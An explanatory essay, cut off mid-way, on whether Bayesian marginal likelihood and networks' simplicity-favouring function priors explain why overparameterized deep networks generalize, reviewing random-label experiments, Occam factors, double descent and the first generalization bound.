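# Does Bayesian marginal likelihood explain why deep networks generalize?

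## What marginal likelihood is and why it can reward simplicity

Marginal likelihood is the probability that a statistical model gives to a data set when the model's parameters are drawn at random from a distribution chosen before anyone saw the data. Bayesian statisticians also call it the evidence and use it to compare models of the same data. A model that could have produced many different data sets divides its probability among them, so a more limited model that fits equally well has a higher marginal likelihood. This resembles Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two adequate explanations, and it follows from the rules of probability without an added penalty for complexity.

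Marginal likelihood has become important for deep learning because it may help explain why large neural networks often predict new data well, even though they can fit almost any training data. In Bayesian explanations, a network's random initial settings amount to a prior distribution that favours simple functions, and marginal likelihood measures how well that prior suits the data. Writers on AI safety are also interested in this account, because whatever determines which function a network learns also determines how it behaves in situations its training data didn't cover.

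### Networks that can fit anything

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the label "dog". Training by stochastic gradient descent adjusts the parameters in small steps, each of which reduces the network's errors on a handful of examples. Training error is the share of the training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source, and generalization is how well a trained network predicts those new examples. A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than training examples.

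For decades, statistical learning theory was the standard account of when low training error predicts low test error. The theory considers the class of functions that a learning method could return and measures the capacity of that class, which is roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that if the capacity is limited and there is enough data, training error and true error will probably be close for every function in the class. A class with limited capacity would fit patternless labels poorly, so a good fit to real labels is evidence that it has found a pattern.

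Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether networks are rigid in this sense. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random label, then trained standard networks on the scrambled data without changing the training settings. One of these networks, a small version of the Inception architecture, has 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for each training image. They also tried a larger Inception network on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

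| Data and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Test accuracy on random labels is no better than guessing because the training labels carry no information about the test labels. The surprising result is the training accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the training labels, and test error climbed steadily with the share scrambled. All the figures in the table come from training without regularizers, which are methods for discouraging overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. Adding two regularizers raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels only to 89.05%, so regularizers help but can hardly be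 the main cause of generalization.

The same paper proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples that have d input numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 images, which the experimenters cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

These results undercut explanations that rest on capacity. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is the average success of a function class at matching random labels. A class that matches them perfectly gets the maximum value, which makes the resulting bound on test error trivial. Counting only the functions that training can reach doesn't avoid the problem, because ordinary training produced the networks that memorized random labels. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio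 and colleagues, 2021) calls the size of this reachable part the effective capacity. A 2026 retrospective essay, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, correctly limits what the experiment rules out to complexity measures that depend only on the function class and on data-independent features of the learning algorithm. The architecture and the algorithm were the same for true and random labels, so whatever separates learning from memorizing has to depend on the labels.

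The classical theorems are still true, but they no longer explain why deep networks generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that limited capacity is a condition for a worst-case guarantee, and that a method can generalize well without such a guarantee. They think the newer accounts, which appeal to the simplicity of the individual function learned, still leave a gap in the explanation.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

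Marginal likelihood depends on the labels. It is defined for a Bayesian model, which includes more than an architecture. MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation*, a 1992 paper that introduced many neural-network researchers to these methods, defines a model M as a functional form with parameters w and two probability distributions. The prior, p(w|M), gives the plausibility of each parameter setting before the data arrive. The likelihood, p(D|w,M), is the probability of the data D if the parameters are w. In classification, the inputs are taken as given and D stands for their labels. Two networks with the same architecture but different priors are therefore different models.

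Bayes' rule combines these into the posterior, the prior after updating on the data:

p(w|D,M) = p(D|w,M) p(w|M) / p(D|M)

The denominator is the marginal likelihood:

p(D|M) = ∫ p(D|w,M) p(w|M) dw

The integral averages the likelihood, which is the probability a parameter setting assigns to the data, over all settings, weighted by the prior. In ordinary training, we instead search for a setting where the likelihood is high. If we repeatedly drew parameters from the prior and sampled labels from the resulting model, the marginal likelihood would be the long-run fraction of draws that exactly matched all the observed labels.

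Each setting of a network's parameters determines a function from inputs to outputs, so a prior over parameters implies a prior over functions. A function's prior probability is the probability that a network with parameters drawn from the parameter prior computes it. Many settings can compute the same function, so a prior spread evenly over parameters may be very uneven over functions.

The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is called the Bayes factor. Multiplying it by the prior odds of the two models gives their odds after seeing the data. If the prior odds were even, the model with the higher marginal likelihood is more probable.

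### Two ways to rewrite it

The chain rule of probability turns marginal likelihood into a product of predictions. For observations d₁ to dₙ,

p(D|M) = p(d₁|M) × p(d₂|d₁,M) × … × p(dₙ|d₁,…,dₙ₋₁,M)

The model predicts the first observation from its prior alone, updates on it, predicts the next, and so on through the data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) traces the use of this factorization back at least to Dawid's "prequential" (predictive sequential) analysis of 1984. Each factor scores a prediction about an observation the model has not yet updated on, which is a good reason to expect some connection with generalization.

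Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, made the connection exact. In leave-p-out cross-validation, an analyst hides p of the n observations, updates the model on the rest and scores its predictions for the hidden ones. They proved that marginal likelihood is equivalent to doing this for every possible hidden set of every size, scoring by the log of the predicted probability, and averaging the results. The average includes the case where all the data are hidden and the model must predict from its prior alone, which *A Parsimonious Tour* calls "a bit odd". Someone who has trained a network on 50,000 images wants to know how well it will predict the next one, but marginal likelihood also counts how well the model would have predicted the first, so it can rank models wrongly.

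The other rewriting starts from Bayes' rule in logarithms. For any parameter setting with some posterior probability,

log p(D|M) = log p(D|w,M) − log [p(w|D,M) / p(w|M)]

The left side does not contain w, so averaging the right side over the posterior leaves its value unchanged:

log p(D|M) = average of log p(D|w,M) under the posterior − KL(posterior ‖ prior)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. Here it is zero if the data leave the prior unchanged, and it grows as the data move probability into regions where the prior had put little. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026), a review of Occam's razor in Bayesian statistics, uses this form to interpret the razor in terms of information. A model scores well when it fits the data with parameters that its prior already made likely.

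### The Occam factor

MacKay explains the penalty on complex models by considering all the data sets that might have occurred. A model's probabilities for these data sets must sum to one. A simple model concentrates its probability on a few of them, while a flexible model spreads the same total over many. If the actual data set is one of those few, the simple model has the higher marginal likelihood, even though the flexible model can fit the data just as well.

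He then puts a number on the penalty. Take a model with one parameter, a prior that is uniform over an interval of width W₀, and a posterior that forms a single narrow peak of width W. The integral is roughly the height of the peak times its width, which gives

p(D|M) ≈ likelihood at the best fit × (W / W₀)

The ratio W / W₀ is the Occam factor, the fraction of the prior range that remains plausible after seeing the data. If the data narrow the parameter to a hundredth of its prior range, the Occam factor is 1/100, as if the model had consisted of a hundred submodels and the data had ruled out all but one. For models with many parameters, MacKay approximates the posterior as a Gaussian peak and calculates its volume from the curvature at the best fit. The resulting estimate of marginal likelihood is called the Laplace approximation.

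In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) compare two models that can both fit data lying on a straight line through the origin. One model is w₁x, and the other is a polynomial with 100 terms, from w₁x to w₁₀₀x¹⁰⁰. Every coefficient has a standard normal prior. A random draw from the first model is always a line and has a fair chance of having roughly the right slope. A draw from the polynomial matches the data only if the other 99 coefficients are also close to zero, which almost never happens.

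The penalty that marginal likelihood places on a parameter depends on how much the data narrow its prior range. A parameter that the data leave free to range over its whole prior has an Occam factor of 1 and adds no penalty. Fowlie shows how much the prior matters in a calculation about a falling object, comparing a quadratic law for its position over time with a cubic law that has one extra coefficient. Four measurements give a Bayes factor of about 120 to 1 in favour of the quadratic law. This is the product of one factor for each successive prediction, roughly 1.2, 2.9, 18 and 2. The third is large because the first two measurements have largely settled the quadratic law's two parameters, so its next prediction is sharp while the cubic law's is still broad. These figures assume a wide prior on the cubic coefficient, with a width of 50 m/s³. When Fowlie makes the width much smaller than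 1 m/s³, the Bayes factor approaches 1 and the extra parameter goes unpenalized.

Marginal likelihood rewards simplicity in the sense that it is higher when a model's predictions cover the data that occurred more narrowly. MacKay similarly notes that the Occam factor, unlike classical capacity, depends on the particular data set.

### From Jeffreys to MacKay

The preference for simple laws entered Bayesian statistics as an explicit choice of prior. In papers published between 1919 and 1923, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving a general law its own lump of prior probability, and in 1921 they assigned higher priors to simpler laws. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, find the next step in a 1932 paper by the biologist Haldane. Two genes picked at random in the plant *Primula sinensis* lie on different chromosomes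 with probability 11/12. If they do, new combinations of their traits appear in the offspring at a rate of exactly one half. If they share a chromosome, the rate can be anything from zero to a half. Haldane's prior therefore had a lump at one half and a thin spread below it. After observing 160 new combinations among 400 seedlings, he calculated that the probability that the genes were on different chromosomes had dropped to about 3%.

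Jeffreys built a general significance test on this kind of prior in 1935 and 1936, and published his book *Theory of Probability* in 1939. He later described the idea as "putting half the probability into a constant being 0" and spreading the rest over a range of values.

Historians and users of the method disagree about how much Jeffreys established. Lotfi and colleagues credit him with showing that Occam's razor is a consequence of probability theory, but *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes his meaning of "simplest law" as unclear and finds no clear argument for choosing such a law beyond common sense. Fowlie attributes the automatic razor, which needs no special prior in favour of simple models, to Jaynes in 1979 and, independently, to Smith and Spiegelhalter in 1980. Jaynes warned in his 1979 work that the conclusion depends on the prior information and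 that one can easily invent cases where Bayes' theorem contradicts Ockham. Gull separated out the Occam factor in 1988.

In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay applied the method to neural networks, comparing networks of varying complexity trained on the same interpolation problem. Networks with higher estimated marginal likelihood had clearly lower test error, though the correlation was much weaker when he used an ill-suited penalty on the weights. He added that no theory yet connected marginal likelihood with generalization.

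### An example with twelve inputs

In a small example, there are twelve inputs, each labeled "yes" or "no", so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible functions. Ten labels are known, and all ten are "yes". We can compare three models, each of which is a prior over these functions.

Model S allows only the two constant functions, "always yes" and "always no", and gives each a probability of 1/2. Model F spreads its prior evenly over all 4,096 functions. Model M gives half its prior to S and half to F, which is the lump-and-spread construction of Haldane and Jeffreys.

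Each function either matches all ten labels or does not, so the marginal likelihood is the total prior probability of the functions that match. For S, this is 1/2. For F, it is 4/4,096 = 1/1,024, because four functions match, one for each way of filling in the two unknown labels. For M, it is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/1,024, or about 0.25.

| Model | Functions allowed | Marginal likelihood | Probability that the eleventh label is "yes" |
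|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 1/2 | 100% |
| F | 4,096 | 1/1,024 | 50% |
| M | 4,096 | about 0.25 | about 99.9% |

Both rewritings give the same numbers. When the marginal likelihood is written as a sequence of predictions, F gives each of the ten labels a probability of 1/2, and these multiply to 1/1,024. M also starts at 1/2, but it gives the second "yes" a probability of 0.75, the third 0.83 and the fourth 0.9, as the constant function gains weight. When it is written as fit and divergence, every function left in the posterior fits perfectly, so only the divergence from the prior remains, which is 1 bit for S, 10 bits for F and almost exactly 2 bits for M.

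M and F can represent the same functions, so their best fit is the same. Their predictions differ because their priors spread probability differently over those functions. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) calls the range of data sets that a model can produce its support, and the distribution of probability over that range its inductive biases. It recommends making the support large and choosing the biases carefully. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this combination a soft inductive bias and recommends it as a way to understand why overparameterized networks generalize. S, by contrast, has a hard bias, so a single "no" among the labels would reduce its marginal likelihood to zero.

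M also reproduces the random-label experiment on a small scale. Suppose the ten known labels had been a random mix of "yes" and "no". M would still contain functions that fit them perfectly, but it would predict the eleventh label at 50%, no better than guessing. Its marginal likelihood would be 1/2,048, about 500 times lower than for the ten "yes" labels, even though the model and its capacity are the same in both cases.

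A model with a high marginal likelihood can still predict badly. If the two unknown labels are "no", M is confidently wrong about the eleventh, while F still gives the right answer a probability of one half. A model can also score highly because it was built after the labels were seen. One with all its prior on "these ten labels will be yes" has a marginal likelihood of 1 and beats all three. MacKay's answer is that this "Sure Thing" hypothesis belongs to a huge family of similar hypotheses and deserves a correspondingly tiny prior. Here the family has 1,024 members, one for each possible string of ten labels, and an even prior over them gives a marginal likelihood of 1/1,024, the same as F's.

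The example contains two claims about generalization. The between-model claim is that architectures or priors with higher marginal likelihood generalize better. Ranking S, M and F by marginal likelihood and expecting the higher-ranked model to predict better is an instance of this claim. The within-model claim is about a single model, here M. Four functions fit the ten labels, but M's function prior favours the constant function so heavily that this function gets more than 99.8% of the posterior, which is why M predicts well if the labels really are constant. For deep learning, the within-model claim is that a network generalizes because its function prior favours, among all the functions that fit the training data, those that predict well.

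## The claim that networks generalize because their priors favour simple functions

The between-model claim and the within-model claim need different evidence. To test the between-model claim, we compare several models of the same data and check whether those with higher marginal likelihood have lower test error. The within-model claim concerns a single network, so we test it by finding which functions the network's random parameters tend to produce and whether those functions predict well. Marginal likelihood is one number for the whole network, so any preference for one fitting function over another has to come from the function prior. Several researchers defend both claims at once, sometimes with an experiment that is relevant to only one.

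### From random parameters to a function prior

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the map that takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function that the network then computes. Suppose we draw the parameters θ from a distribution p(θ), typically the Gaussian that sets the network's weights before training. The function prior is

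P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f] p(θ) dθ

The bracket equals 1 if a network with parameters θ computes f, and 0 otherwise. In practice, researchers treat two networks as computing the same function if they give the same labels on a finite set of inputs, usually the training set S plus a test set. With two classes and 100 test images, 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) functions fit S perfectly, one for each way of labelling the test images.

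Now suppose that the labels contain no noise, so that a function either fits S or doesn't. The likelihood is 1 for a function that gets every training label right and 0 for any other. For every f that fits, Bayes' rule becomes

P(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S) is the marginal likelihood, the total prior probability of the functions that fit the training data. We could in principle sample from this posterior by drawing random parameters until we get a network that makes no training errors.

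If f and g both fit the training data, then P(f|S) / P(g|S) = P(f) / P(g). The data rule out functions that don't fit, but they don't change the relative probabilities of those that do. If f was a million times more probable than g before training, it is still a million times more probable after 10,000 examples that both fit. With a uniform prior over functions, the training labels would carry no information about the test labels, as happened with model F in the twelve-input example. The within-model claim therefore requires P(f) to be very uneven, which depends only on the network, and to be high for the kind of function that generates real data, which also depends on the world.

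### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the unevenness directly in a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The researchers checked that the network could express almost all of them, then sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

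The counts followed Zipf's law, in which the probability of the r-th most common function is proportional to 1/r. The fit needed no adjustable parameters, because the number of possible functions fixes the constant:

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2¹²⁸)

This gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ under a uniform prior. If the law holds for the whole ranking, the top 2⁶⁴ functions, only one in 2⁶⁴ of the total, have about half of the prior probability. The estimate of one half is an extrapolation, since even ten billion samples reach only the top of the ranking.

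To measure how simple each function was, the researchers wrote it as a string of 128 zeros and ones and calculated the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a string keeps repeating earlier patterns. Every high-probability function had low complexity. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest Boolean expression for the function, also correlated with probability, although some functions were regular by one measure but not by another.

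There is a theoretical reason to expect this. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K(f), is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Nobody can compute it in general, so researchers use estimates such as Lempel-Ziv complexity. In earlier work, Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a bound for a broad class of simple maps from inputs to outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. A common output of a simple map has a short description, because one can describe it by stating the map and the output's place in the list of the map's most common outputs. A function with no short description therefore can't be common. The bound stops complex functions from having high probability, but it doesn't prove that a network's prior is uneven, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge. The main evidence that the prior is uneven is the sampling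 experiment.

Counting is infeasible for larger networks, so the researchers used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A network with random, independent weights becomes a Gaussian process in the limit of infinitely wide layers. For ten MNIST images of handwritten digits, ten million random networks of finite width produced each labelling about as often as the Gaussian process did. The researchers then estimated the probabilities of labellings of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by a four-layer convolutional network. The more probable labellings had fewer images close to a boundary between classes, a rough sign of simplicity.

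The function prior also favours properties more specific than simplicity. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov gave random weights to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and measured the correlation between its outputs for pairs of MNIST digits. When the weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation was 0.88 to 0.90 for two images of the same digit and 0.75 to 0.85 for images of different digits. Even before training, the network tended to treat two sevens as more alike than a seven and a one. They also cite the random-label paper by Zhang and colleagues, in which passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network raised the accuracy of a simple classifier from 54% to 71%. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters all over an image, which seems to shape the prior in ways that a general measure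 of complexity would miss.

### True labels and scrambled labels

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether the prior suits real data by comparing real labels with scrambled ones. They trained a convolutional and a fully connected network on 10,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with the labels reduced to two classes and a growing share of them randomized. The networks always reached zero training error, but as the share of random labels grew, test error rose and the estimated marginal likelihood fell by many orders of magnitude. A network with random weights is therefore far more likely to produce the true labels of all 10,000 images than the scrambled ones, although both are very unlikely.

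Wilson and Izmailov found the same decline in two other models, a Gaussian process on two classes of CIFAR-10 and a 20-layer residual network on all ten. They also repeated the random-label experiment with a Gaussian process, to show that the puzzle isn't unique to neural networks. The Gaussian process fitted 100% of the random training labels, with a test accuracy of 10.4%. On true labels, it fitted only 72.8% of the training set, with a test accuracy of 54.3%. They describe this as an exact reproduction, which is a little generous, because the original networks fitted true and random labels alike. The experiment still shows that a standard Bayesian model can memorize noise and also learn from real labels.

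Wilson and Izmailov argue that a good architecture for images gives high marginal likelihood to structured image data, and that neural networks generalize because their function priors favour such data. The scrambling experiments support the second claim by showing that the prior favours real labels over noise. But they change the labels, not the model, so they can't show that, of two architectures trained on the same real labels, the one with the higher marginal likelihood will classify new images better.

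For that, someone has to vary the model, as Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, did in a very small setting. They used logistic regression, which is in effect a network without hidden layers, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had 785 parameters and 800 training images. During training they added a penalty on large weights, with a strength λ. This penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on the weights that becomes narrower as λ grows, so each value of λ defines a different model. They estimated the marginal likelihood of each with the Laplace approximation:

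log P(S) ≈ −C(w₀) − ½ Σ ln(λᵢ / λ)

C(w₀) is the training cost at the best weights w₀, including the penalty, and λᵢ is the curvature of that cost in the i-th direction. The second term is the logarithm of the Occam factor, so high curvature lowers the marginal likelihood. Other researchers had objected to the idea that flat minima generalize better, because rescaling the parameters can change the curvature arbitrarily. Smith and Le reply that rescaling changes λ in the same proportion, so the ratio λᵢ/λ stays the same.

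They compared each model with a null model that gives every label a probability of one half. On 800 labels, the null model has a log marginal likelihood of −800 ln 2, or about −555. With random labels, this was higher than the log marginal likelihood of logistic regression at every value of λ. With true labels, logistic regression had the higher marginal likelihood once the penalty was strong enough. The λ with the highest marginal likelihood also gave the lowest test cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability a model gives to the correct test labels. This supports the between-model claim, at least for one family of models that differ only in the width of the prior.

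In the same results, however, logistic regression with true labels and a weak penalty classified new images accurately but had a far lower marginal likelihood than the null model, which only guesses. Its predictions were usually right but much too confident, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes severely. Marginal likelihood tracked the quality of the predicted probabilities, so anyone using it to choose the more accurate model would have chosen the wrong one.

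Smith and Le extended their account to deep networks by argument, since they couldn't compute the curvature for millions of parameters. They proposed that the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which grows as the batch size (the number of examples per step) shrinks, drives the parameters towards broad minima with high marginal likelihood. They expected test accuracy to peak at an intermediate batch size, because too little noise would leave the network in a sharp minimum and too much would prevent a good fit. They derived that the best batch size should be proportional to the learning rate and to the size of the training set. In a network with one hidden layer of 800 units, it was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. This is good evidence for their analysis of the noise, but they didn't measure the marginal likelihood of the minima. They also give the training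 algorithm a larger role in generalization than do Valle Pérez and colleagues, who regard the function prior as the main source.

### Weakening the preference for simple functions

Random networks favour simple functions, but this may not be why trained networks generalize. One test is to weaken the preference and see whether generalization suffers. This was difficult for a long time because most of the networks in these studies use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Changing the spread of a ReLU network's random weights barely affects its function prior.

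Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* by using tanh units, whose output levels off for large positive and negative inputs. As the standard deviation of the weights, σ, increases, a deep tanh network passes from an ordered regime into a chaotic one, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the preference for simple functions is weaker. The researchers used the same seven-input functions as Valle Pérez and colleagues, with a network of ten layers and 40 units per layer. They trained it on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target function.

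About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any training set of this size. A learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple targets, the network with σ = 1 made far fewer test errors than the network with σ = 8. The σ = 1 network usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets, as the within-model claim implies, because a preference for simple functions doesn't help when the target is complex.

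It may seem odd that the σ = 8 network did so poorly, because its prior still favours simplicity by a huge margin. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. The trouble is that complex functions are so much more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−αK), then all the functions of complexity K together have a probability proportional to

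2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

When α = 1, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same share of the prior. Sampling showed roughly this pattern for σ = 1. If α = 0.8, a single function of complexity 50 is about a trillion times more probable than a single function of complexity 100, but all the functions of complexity 100 together are about 1,000 times more probable than all those of complexity 50. A random network will therefore almost always compute a complex function.

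The researchers then used the prior to predict the outcome of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. The posterior probability of ending up at complexity K should therefore be roughly proportional to

P(K) × (1 − ε_K)^m

Here P(K) is the prior share of that level of complexity, and ε_K is the average error of the five best functions at that level. Using the best one or the best fifty instead made little difference. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks for three targets, several training-set sizes and both values of σ.

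In the simpler experiment, a large σ might have harmed generalization by disrupting training, because σ determines where gradient descent starts as well as the function prior. The Bayesian prediction does not depend on how the networks were trained, yet it still accounts for most of the difference between the two networks.

Another of their experiments replaced the soft preference with a hard limit on complexity. They discarded every trained network whose function exceeded the limit, and then raised the limit. For the learner that picked at random among functions that fit the training data, test error grew steadily as the limit rose above the target's complexity. For the σ = 1 network, test error hardly changed, because the network seldom learned the complex functions that the higher limit allowed. The prior made limiting capacity, the classical protection against overfitting, unnecessary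 in this case.

These results are the best evidence for the within-model claim in this group of studies, because the researchers changed the prior and generalization changed as predicted. Comparing σ = 1 with σ = 8 also compares two models. Mingard and colleagues connect this comparison to marginal likelihood through a generalization bound, in which a higher P(S) gives a lower upper bound on the expected error.

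There is less evidence from realistic data. In fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, test error rose with σ and with depth. For the MNIST images, the researchers also confirmed that random networks with a larger σ compute more complex functions. Both systems were too large for them to calculate the posterior. Their explanation covers why high-capacity networks generalize at all, but not how design and tuning make a good network better. They think much of the recent progress in large language models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further preferences that the training algorithm introduces.

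### Large models with a soft preference

If a suitable prior can replace a limit on capacity, the lesson ought to apply outside neural networks. Wilson argues that it does, and that deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalization. His main example is a polynomial with many terms, trained to minimize

−log p(y | f(x, w)) + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

The first part measures how badly the polynomial fits the data. The second penalizes its coefficients, more heavily for higher powers of x. The fitted polynomial can still include higher-order terms, but the penalty keeps them small unless the lower-order terms can't fit the data. Wilson shows that a polynomial of order 150 with this kind of penalty follows simple and complicated patterns reasonably well and can also fit pure noise perfectly, which is the behaviour that seemed strange in deep networks. He also compared three polynomials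 on three regression problems: one of order 2, one of order 15, and one of order 15 with the penalty. The penalized one did at least as well as the others at every training set size.

A polynomial example in Bishop's 2006 machine learning textbook is also relevant to the between-model claim. The book uses it to illustrate marginal likelihood, which selects a polynomial of intermediate order. Wilson attributes this result to a bad prior that gave every coefficient the same variance regardless of its order, but readers could easily conclude that marginal likelihood favours medium-sized models in general.

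Wilson's penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(2γʲ) on the j-th coefficient. At x = 1, the variance of a random polynomial's output is the sum of the coefficient variances, which we can calculate for γ = 2.

| Order of polynomial | Output variance, equal prior variances of ½ | Output variance, prior variances of 1/(2 × 2ʲ) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.875 |
| 15 | 8 | just under 1 |
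| 150 | 75.5 | just under 1 |

If the prior gives every coefficient the same variance, as in the 100-term polynomial of Lotfi and colleagues, each added term makes curves drawn from the prior wilder, so marginal likelihood eventually falls as the order rises. When the variances shrink for higher-order terms, a polynomial of order 150 generates almost the same curves between −1 and 1 as one of order 15, so the two have almost the same marginal likelihood. Wilson notes that Rasmussen and Ghahramani found in 2000 that marginal likelihood can favour large models. They used sums of waves instead of powers of x, with a similar prior that shrank the higher-order terms.

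Wilson's argument has consequences for network design. A convolutional network has a hard constraint to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image. One could instead start with a more general network and penalize departures from this behaviour. Wilson cites work by Finzi and colleagues in which, for molecules, whose properties don't change under rotation, a soft preference for rotational symmetry worked about as well as a strict constraint. The soft preference worked much better where the symmetry was only approximate.

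The polynomial shows that a very flexible model can generalize if its prior suits the data, but not that neural networks have such a prior. Wilson's evidence that they do comes from measurements like those of Goldblum and colleagues, who found that neural networks, and large transformers especially, favour outputs with low Kolmogorov complexity, and that real data tend to have low complexity too. He grants that nobody fully understands why larger networks seem to have a stronger preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues ask whether such a preference would explain the networks' success.

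### Double descent

Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets larger. The error usually peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. This pattern seems hard to reconcile with an account based on Occam's razor, because the second fall means that very large models can predict better than smaller ones.

*Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) illustrates the pattern with polynomials fitted to 20 noisy points from the curve sin(5x). A polynomial of degree 5 captures the shape well. At around degree 20, the curve passes through every point but swings wildly between them, and test error peaks. The error falls again beyond about degree 30. Near the peak, essentially only one polynomial fits all the points, so the fitting method must return it even if it swings wildly. At degree 50, with 51 coefficients,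 infinitely many polynomials fit, and the method selects the one with the smallest coefficients. The within-model claim is about a preference between fitting functions, which can only have an effect when more than one function fits.

Polson and Sokolov give this a Bayesian form. For a given model, they average the squared error of the best estimate over parameters drawn from the model's prior and the data those parameters generate. Bayesian double descent occurs when this error falls again after the number of parameters exceeds the number of observations. They argue that the prior on the parameters given the model causes this pattern. They also argue that it is compatible with Occam's razor, since a large model with a suitable prior can have a low error even when marginal likelihood favours a smaller one. Their polynomial demonstration fits this interpretation, because choosing the smallest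 coefficients is the limit of using the same Gaussian prior on every coefficient as the assumed noise goes to zero. But the demonstration is only an illustration, since it uses one target curve and an ordinary fitting method, and doesn't calculate the Bayesian average in their definition.

Polson and Sokolov also write that marginal likelihood will always favour models with fewer parameters, which is too strong. As the table shows, extra coefficients with small prior variances barely lower the marginal likelihood, and a larger model can still be favoured if it fits better. The claim is closer to true for the Bayesian information criterion, an approximation to log marginal likelihood that subtracts ½ log n for each parameter, where n is the number of observations. They warn that this approximation is poor when there are more parameters than observations.

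Wilson and Izmailov expected that a proper Bayesian average with a reasonable prior would have no peak. They trained residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and randomly reshuffled 20% of the labels in some runs. Networks trained in the ordinary way showed double descent, especially with the reshuffled labels. Averaging predictions over a Gaussian region around one trained solution reduced the peak. When they averaged over several such regions from independent training runs, the peak vanished and error fell steadily as width increased. This suggests that the peak comes partly from relying on a single solution when many fit the data, although their method only approximates an average over the true posterior.

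### Whether training follows the posterior

Applying the function prior to ordinary networks also requires assuming that gradient training finds each function that fits the data about as often as sampling from the posterior would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by training a network up to a million times on 10,000 MNIST images and recording its labels for 100 test images. Of some 10³⁰ possible labellings, the same few tens made up 90% of the probability under both training and the estimated posterior, and the two probabilities for each labelling typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The assumption is therefore a good first approximation for small networks on easy two-class tasks. The optimizer and its settings still caused measurable differences, and the paper cites work by Wenzel and colleagues that found larger gaps between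 trained networks and finite-width Bayesian ones.

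## What generalization bounds based on marginal likelihood guarantee

A generalization bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on a model's expected test error, calculated from the training data. These bounds are the strongest formal support for the Bayesian account because, under stated conditions, they guarantee good predictions when the prior gives enough probability to the training data.

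### The price of an improbable hypothesis

Suppose we can list all the functions that a learning method might return, and we give each function h a prior probability P(h). We then draw n training examples independently from some source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function on the list satisfies

expected test error ≤ training error + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n)

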